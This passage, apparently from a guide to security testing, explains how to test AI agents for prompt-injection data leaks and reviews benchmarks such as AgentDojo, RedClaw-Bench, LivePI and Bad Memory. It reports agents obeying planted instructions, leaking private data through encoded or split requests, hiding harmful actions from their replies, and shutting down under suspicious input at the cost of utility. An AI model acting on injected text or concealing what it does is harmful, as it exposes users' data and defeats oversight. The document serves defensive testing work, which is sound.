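The tester first writes down where the attacker can place text, what they know about the user and the agent, and what they can observe afterwards. Even small details can change the result. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on a simulated banking agent. The attack succeeded in 16.8% of cases when its text used the correct names of the user and the model, and in 12.7% when it named neither.

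*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker reach the agent only through things the agent reads, such as emails, web pages and files. The paper objects to tests that let the attacker write to the agent through the user's own chat, because an agent has little reason to refuse to edit a settings file when the request seems to come from its user.

The tester next needs separate accounts that contain no real personal data, because even if every attack fails, the data passes through the model provider's servers and ends up in logs. The "attacker's" mailbox and web server should also belong to the tester, so that a successful attack sends nothing to a stranger. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a cryptocurrency wallet that held a limited balance and test accounts for email and three chat services. Li and colleagues kept everything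 inside the test machine, where the addresses of the invented web pages led to a local server.

The tester then fills the mailbox, notes and memory with invented data, some of it tagged with marker strings. A marker string, or canary, is a sequence of characters that appears in only one record. If a marker turns up in a web request, the tester knows which record leaked. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a benchmark that never reuses a marker between tasks, so a leak in one can't be mistaken for a leftover from another. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (2026), an early benchmark for OpenClaw, also uses honey tokens, which are fake credentials planted as bait.

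Markers alone aren't enough, because a real mailbox contains few meaningless strings and an agent may handle them differently from ordinary facts. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) also uses fake identifiers in the correct format and facts written as normal sentences. A test mailbox modelled on Ruth Hale's could have a marker in a tax draft, a plausible account number in a bank notice, and a sentence about epilepsy medication in a clinic letter.

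### Choosing tasks and checking the cases

The tasks should resemble the user's everyday requests, and the tester has to list in advance which private fields each task needs. In *AgentLeak*, two specialists rated every field for each scenario. The typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task needed three.

Tasks also differ in how much they leave to outside text. Ruth might give the assistant an address to save, ask it to pay a bill whose amount is in a file, or tell it to do whatever is on a shared to-do list. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the user left the choice of action to outside text. The rates for the two more precise types of request were 43.3% and 63.9%. A test with only precise requests would therefore make an assistant look safer than it is for someone who delegates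 freely.

Each case also needs checking before it counts. Li and colleagues require an observable sign of success, and they reject a case if that sign is already present before the agent starts. They also make sure the agent will encounter the attack text during the task. If the text is in a file that the agent never opens, the test will wrongly record that the agent resisted the attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes another check, in which the agent receives the attacker's goal as if it were the user's request. If the agent can't achieve the goal even then, a failed attack isn't evidence that the agent is secure.

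### Running the tasks and watching what leaves

The tester runs every task with and without the attack, and repeats each version several times because models' output varies. Each run should start from a fresh copy of the environment. A test of memory needs several sessions in the same copy, with only the agent's own stored data carrying over between them.

An agent's chat replies are a poor place to look for leaks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) analyses the Gray Swan contest, in which contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times in 272,000 attempts, and no model withstood every attack.

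The OpenClaw benchmark that uses unique markers covers nine outputs, including outgoing messages, memory writes, changes to settings and the results of scheduled jobs. The table adapts this list to Ruth's assistant and adds the routes described in earlier sections.

| Possible way out | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Reply in the chat window | The full text, plus any image or preview the app requests |
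| Mail, chat messages and invitations | Sent items, and what arrives in the recipients' test accounts |
| Tool calls | The complete arguments of every call |
| Web requests and name lookups | The logs of the tester's own web server and name server |
| Shared notes and generated files | Every new or changed file, and requests that follow minutes later |
| Memory and settings | The contents before and after each session |
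| Scheduled jobs | Anything the agent sends after the session ends |

A change to the agent's memory or settings doesn't send data out by itself, but it may cause a leak later. With a hosted assistant, the tester usually can't see all the tool calls and has to rely on what reaches the test accounts and servers. Even if the server log is empty, the agent may have sent data somewhere else.

### Measuring leaks and usefulness

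The **attack success rate** is the share of attack runs that reach the attacker's goal. It depends on what counts as the goal. Alizadeh and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent leaked any of the requested data, so leaking a home address counted as much as leaking a complete profile. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, separates partial progress from completing the attacker's goal. An agent that starts the attacker's task and then gives up has been misled but may not have leaked anything.

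The **share of private fields leaked** measures how much went out. Let *P* be the set of private fields that a particular recipient has no right to receive, and *L* the set of those that reached them. The share for that run is

|*L*| / |*P*|

*P* depends on the recipient. If the test mailbox has 30 private fields and a clinic may receive three of them, *P* has 27 fields for the clinic and 30 for a stranger.

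Suppose a tester runs 20 attacks in which a stranger tries to get all 30 fields. Sixteen runs leak nothing, and the other four leak 1, 1, 2 and 26 fields. If any leaked field counts as a success, the attack success rate is 4/20, or 20%. The average share leaked is 30/(20 × 30), or 5%. Readers can't tell from either number that one run leaked 26 of the 30 fields, so the report should include the worst run as well. It should also list passwords and medical facts separately, since Ruth can change only the passwords.

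The tester should measure **utility**, the share of legitimate tasks completed, both with and without an attack. Benchmarks differ in how they define the figure with an attack, called **utility under attack**. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as useful only if the agent does the user's task and the attack has no side effects. Li and colleagues score the task and the side effects separately, so a run still counts as useful if the agent answers Ruth's client properly but also emails her tax draft to a stranger. Figures from the two benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

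An agent that stops working whenever it meets a suspicious email may leak nothing, but any stranger can disable it by sending one. Testers can detect this problem only by measuring the agent's utility under attack. In Alizadeh and colleagues' first experiment, most models completed 15 to 50 percentage points fewer tasks under attack.

### Leaks that a text search misses

Searching the logs for marker strings produces almost no false alarms but finds only word-for-word copies. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared detection methods on 1,000 labelled pieces of agent output.

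| Detection method | Leaks found | Flagged items that were real leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search for markers | 8.0% | 100% |
| Markers and known formats, such as card numbers | 18.0% | 98.9% |
| Both, plus a language model that judges meaning | 93.4% | 95.2% |

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) found a much smaller gap between exact copies and all leaks. Of 200 samples, 88 contained an exact copy of private data and another 12 revealed something useful without one, so an exact search would have missed 12 of the 100 leaks. The share of leaks a search misses evidently depends on what the tester planted and on whether the agent tends to copy or summarise.

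A simple search misses three kinds of leak. A partial leak might contain the last four digits of an account number. A paraphrase might say that Ruth "can't drive at the moment because of her condition". An encoded leak contains the data in altered characters or spreads it over many requests, as in the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT. To catch these, the tester can search for fragments, decode common formats first, and join all requests from a session before checking them.

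A planted fact is more likely to survive rewriting than a planted string of characters. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents back to their owners, explains that rewriting a text destroys a marker string even if the rewriter doesn't know which string is the marker. It proposes using facts as markers instead. These should look ordinary in their setting, so that they are hard to spot, and matter to the task, so that removing them makes the task harder. For example, if only one of the invented bookkeeper's clients runs a bakery with a second branch, a summary that mentions a small bakery chain still points to that client's file.

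A language model has to recognise such paraphrases, and it makes mistakes. The full method in the table wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless pieces, so a tester would see about 48 false alarms in 1,000 pieces of output from an agent that leaked nothing. A person should therefore read a sample of the alarms. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an attack good enough to mislead the agent may also mislead the model that grades it, so they use ordinary software to check what changed, such as whether an email went to the attacker's address.

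Searching an agent's output for a secret misses some leaks, as when the agent's choice of restaurant reveals the user's diet. The tester can look for these by running the same task on two copies of the mailbox that differ in one secret, and comparing everything the agent sends out. Because the model's output varies even when the data is the same, this takes many runs on each copy. A consistent difference between the copies means the secret affects what an outsider sees, even if no message mentions it.

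### From InjecAgent and AgentDojo to harder tests

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large benchmarks of indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. Its 1,054 cases include attempts to cause harmful actions and to steal private data. Of the 30 agents tested, one built on GPT-4 followed the attack in 24% of cases. Adding a standard phrase that reinforced the planted instruction nearly doubled that rate. Each case gave the model a prepared tool result that already contained the hostile text, so the benchmark didn't test whether an agent would come across that text while planning and carrying out a user's task.

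AgentDojo, published a few months later, tests agents on whole tasks. Its first version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to give 629 security test cases. The models of the time completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones tried to follow the planted instruction but failed.

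AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 pairs of tasks and attacks, and researchers still use it to compare defences, including most of those in the two previous sections. Its standard attacks have become too weak to test current models. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a later benchmark with more open-ended tasks, and at most 1% of attacks succeeded. On DTap, which simulates more than 50 environments modelled on services such as Google Workspace and PayPal, 40.0% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and 25.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo alone is therefore weak evidence that a vendor's agent is secure.

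### Personal data from a banking agent

AgentDojo's own theft cases mostly involve data that is already in text the attacker controls or in a message the attacker specifies. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get personal data the agent had seen earlier in the task. They used AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and four versions of one attack, which asked the agent to email different combinations of a password, an account balance and an address.

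Attacks succeeded about 20% of the time on average across six models, and 40% of the time against Llama 4. The type of data requested made a large difference, so a tester who planted only passwords would have concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was safe. Requests for the password alone failed against every model except Llama 4, but requests that left out the password succeeded against Claude in 93% of cases.

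Requests for a password together with other details succeeded more often, although many of the models sent the other details without the password. These models are now old, but the result agrees with *AgentCIScope*, in which newer agents protected card numbers better than bookings and preferences.

The researchers then tested defences on GPT-4o. Two of them reduced the attack success rate to 0%: a classifier that scanned tool results, and a rule that repeated the user's request after every tool call. They later wrote 32 more banking tasks and retested on all 48. The average attack success rate without a defence was about 15%, and no defence reduced it to 0%. Repeating the request, which had worked on the benchmark's original 16 tasks, lost most of its protective effect. Attacks succeeded most often on tasks that involved looking up account details or authorising something, where emailing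 personal data looks most like part of the task.

### Rules already planted in memory

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after a malicious instruction has reached an agent's memory. They built a workspace of files for an invented software engineer, with notes on finances, coding preferences and standing instructions for the agent. They put a harmful rule into one of the files themselves, then gave the agent an ordinary task.

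One rule required the agent to include code that displays the user's private login key in every new program file. The table shows how often each model obeyed, and each figure is based on ten trials. In the repeated test, the agent did a coding task, an unrelated task and then a second coding task. The last column shows how often the rule was still in the agent's files at the end.

| Model and agent | Single session | Repeated test, first coding task | Repeated test, second coding task | Rule still present |
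|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Code | 80% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Haiku followed the rule more often the second time because the first session had left the harmful code in the project, where it looked like an established practice. Opus never followed the rule but never removed it either, so it would still be there if Jordan later switched to a cheaper model. Testers should therefore inspect the memory files after every run, even when the agent behaved well.

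A model that resisted one attack goal didn't necessarily resist others. GPT-5.5 always refused to expose the key, but in all ten single-session trials it followed a planted rule to recommend a particular credit card.

The figures are rough. Haiku scored 80% in the single session and 60% in the first coding task of the repeated test, even though the two had the same set-up. The code also displayed the key without sending it anywhere, so the test measured whether the agent would write dangerous code, not whether a thief would receive the data.

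Gadgil and colleagues say that in their early attempts, they could not easily get the agents to save malicious text from outside. MemGhost's emails, described earlier, usually succeeded during scheduled mail checks. The difference probably reflects how much effort went into the attacks as well as which agents were tested.

### OpenClaw and similar agents

RedClaw-Bench, which Li and colleagues published with *AutoRedClaw* in October 2026, is the broadest of these evaluations. It has 330 cases and covers seven agents. In 150 cases, an attacker uses outside content to try to plant harmful text in the agent's instructions, memory, user profile, persona file or skills. Another 150 begin with that text already in place and test whether the agent acts on it. The other 30 are ordinary injections within one session.

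The table gives each agent's average over up to four models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4). Li and colleagues ran Codex only with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code only with Sonnet 4.5.

| Agent | Planting succeeds | Utility, planting cases | Planted text takes effect | Utility, planted-text cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
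| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |

The software around the model evidently matters a great deal, since with GPT-5.4, planting succeeded in 64.7% of cases in OpenClaw but only 9.3% in SeClaw. SeClaw, NemoClaw and ZeroClaw are all designed with security in mind, and the two that resisted best also completed fewer tasks than OpenClaw.

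The rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 20% of the planting cases they generated passed this filter, as did 46% of the others. When they ran the benchmark on that same combination, planting succeeded in 81.3% of cases, so roughly one in five planting attacks failed when repeated. The two coding agents' percentages can't be based on 150 cases, since 65.0% of 150 is 97.5, so they probably come from a smaller set.

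Multiplying OpenClaw's two rates (0.657 × 0.692, or about 45%) doesn't give the success rate of a complete attack, because the text that the agent saved in one half of the benchmark isn't the text that the researchers planted in the other half. Only a test that follows the same attack from the email to the later session, as *Trojan Hippo* does, can measure the complete theft. RedClaw-Bench's totals also aren't rates of data theft, because they cover nine types of harm, including the destruction of files. The same is true of the totals in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), in which data exfiltration is one of 13 categories.

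*LivePI* is smaller but closer to real use, because it tests OpenClaw with working mail and chat accounts. Its 169 cases include attempts to make the agent send a summary of the inbox to a stranger or search the computer for wallet details. The overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These totals combine attack routes with very different success rates. Email attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, while messages in a group chat succeeded every time with all five models. With Opus, 15 of the 18 successful attacks came through group chats. Zhao and colleagues traced the group chat results to OpenClaw, which passed messages from other members of the group to the model in the same form as the user's own. Keeping the agent out of group chats would avoid most of the attacks that worked with Opus. The researchers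 did not repeat the runs or give margins of error, and only four cases tested links to code repositories, so the 50% to 100% success rates for those links suggest a risk but are not reliable estimates of it.

### Why the attacks have to change

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence against text that its developers may have seen. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with AgentDojo's standard attack, then had a language model revise the attack in six rounds, giving it only each version's success rate. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter.

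A fixed set of attacks can also make a useless defence look good. The standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so its success rate would have been close to zero with any defence added. *AutoDojo* did not defeat every defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged over several defences, the highest success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that defences tested only on fixed benchmarks "should not be regarded as robust".

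An adaptive test can fail too. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models against injection, describes trying an automated attacker on its own model. The attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of security and limits its claims to fixed attacks. A tester in the same position should try a different attacker, or first confirm that the attacker can defeat an undefended version of the agent. Ma and colleagues' revised attacks sometimes did worse than the standard one, so it makes sense to run both and report the higher rate.

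Adaptive tests need held-out cases, which nobody used while developing the attack or the defence. Suppose an automated attacker tries 50 versions of an email on the same 20 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 10%. Each version has about a 4.3% chance of succeeding on five or more tasks, so the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.957⁵⁰, or about 89%. The tester would then probably report a success rate of 25% or more for an attack that works 10% of the time. Scoring the winning version on new tasks removes this error, which is why Piet and colleagues developed their attacks in one environment and measured them in another.

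A defence can look stronger than it is when its designers tune it to the attacks in the test. Zhao and colleagues added a filter and rules for tool calls to OpenClaw, including seven rules written for the sensitive resources in their test. No attack in *LivePI* then succeeded, and the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls on ordinary tasks. As they acknowledge, they aimed the rules at the benchmark's attacks, so the result doesn't show how well the rules would stop other attacks. A vendor can avoid this problem by having someone else write the final test cases and keep them private. Gray Swan keeps most of its benchmark private partly for this reason.

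### What a clean result allows

Suppose a tester runs 20 independent attacks on Ruth's assistant and nothing leaks. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

The true leak rate could therefore be as high as about 14%, at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. When ten trials produce no leaks, as in *Bad Memory*, the limit is about 26%. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester needs 299 attacks without a leak.

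A low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.634

or about 63%. Sending 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. At the 14% that the clean test of 20 couldn't rule out, ten malicious emails would be enough for a 78% chance of theft.

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but often they aren't. If an assistant always resists one particular email, sending it 100 times gains the attacker nothing, but one of 100 different emails might succeed. Likewise, running 20 test cases 15 times each gives 300 results but reveals little about how the assistant would handle a twenty-first case. Testers should therefore use most of their runs on different tasks and attacks, with just enough repeats to see how much the results vary.
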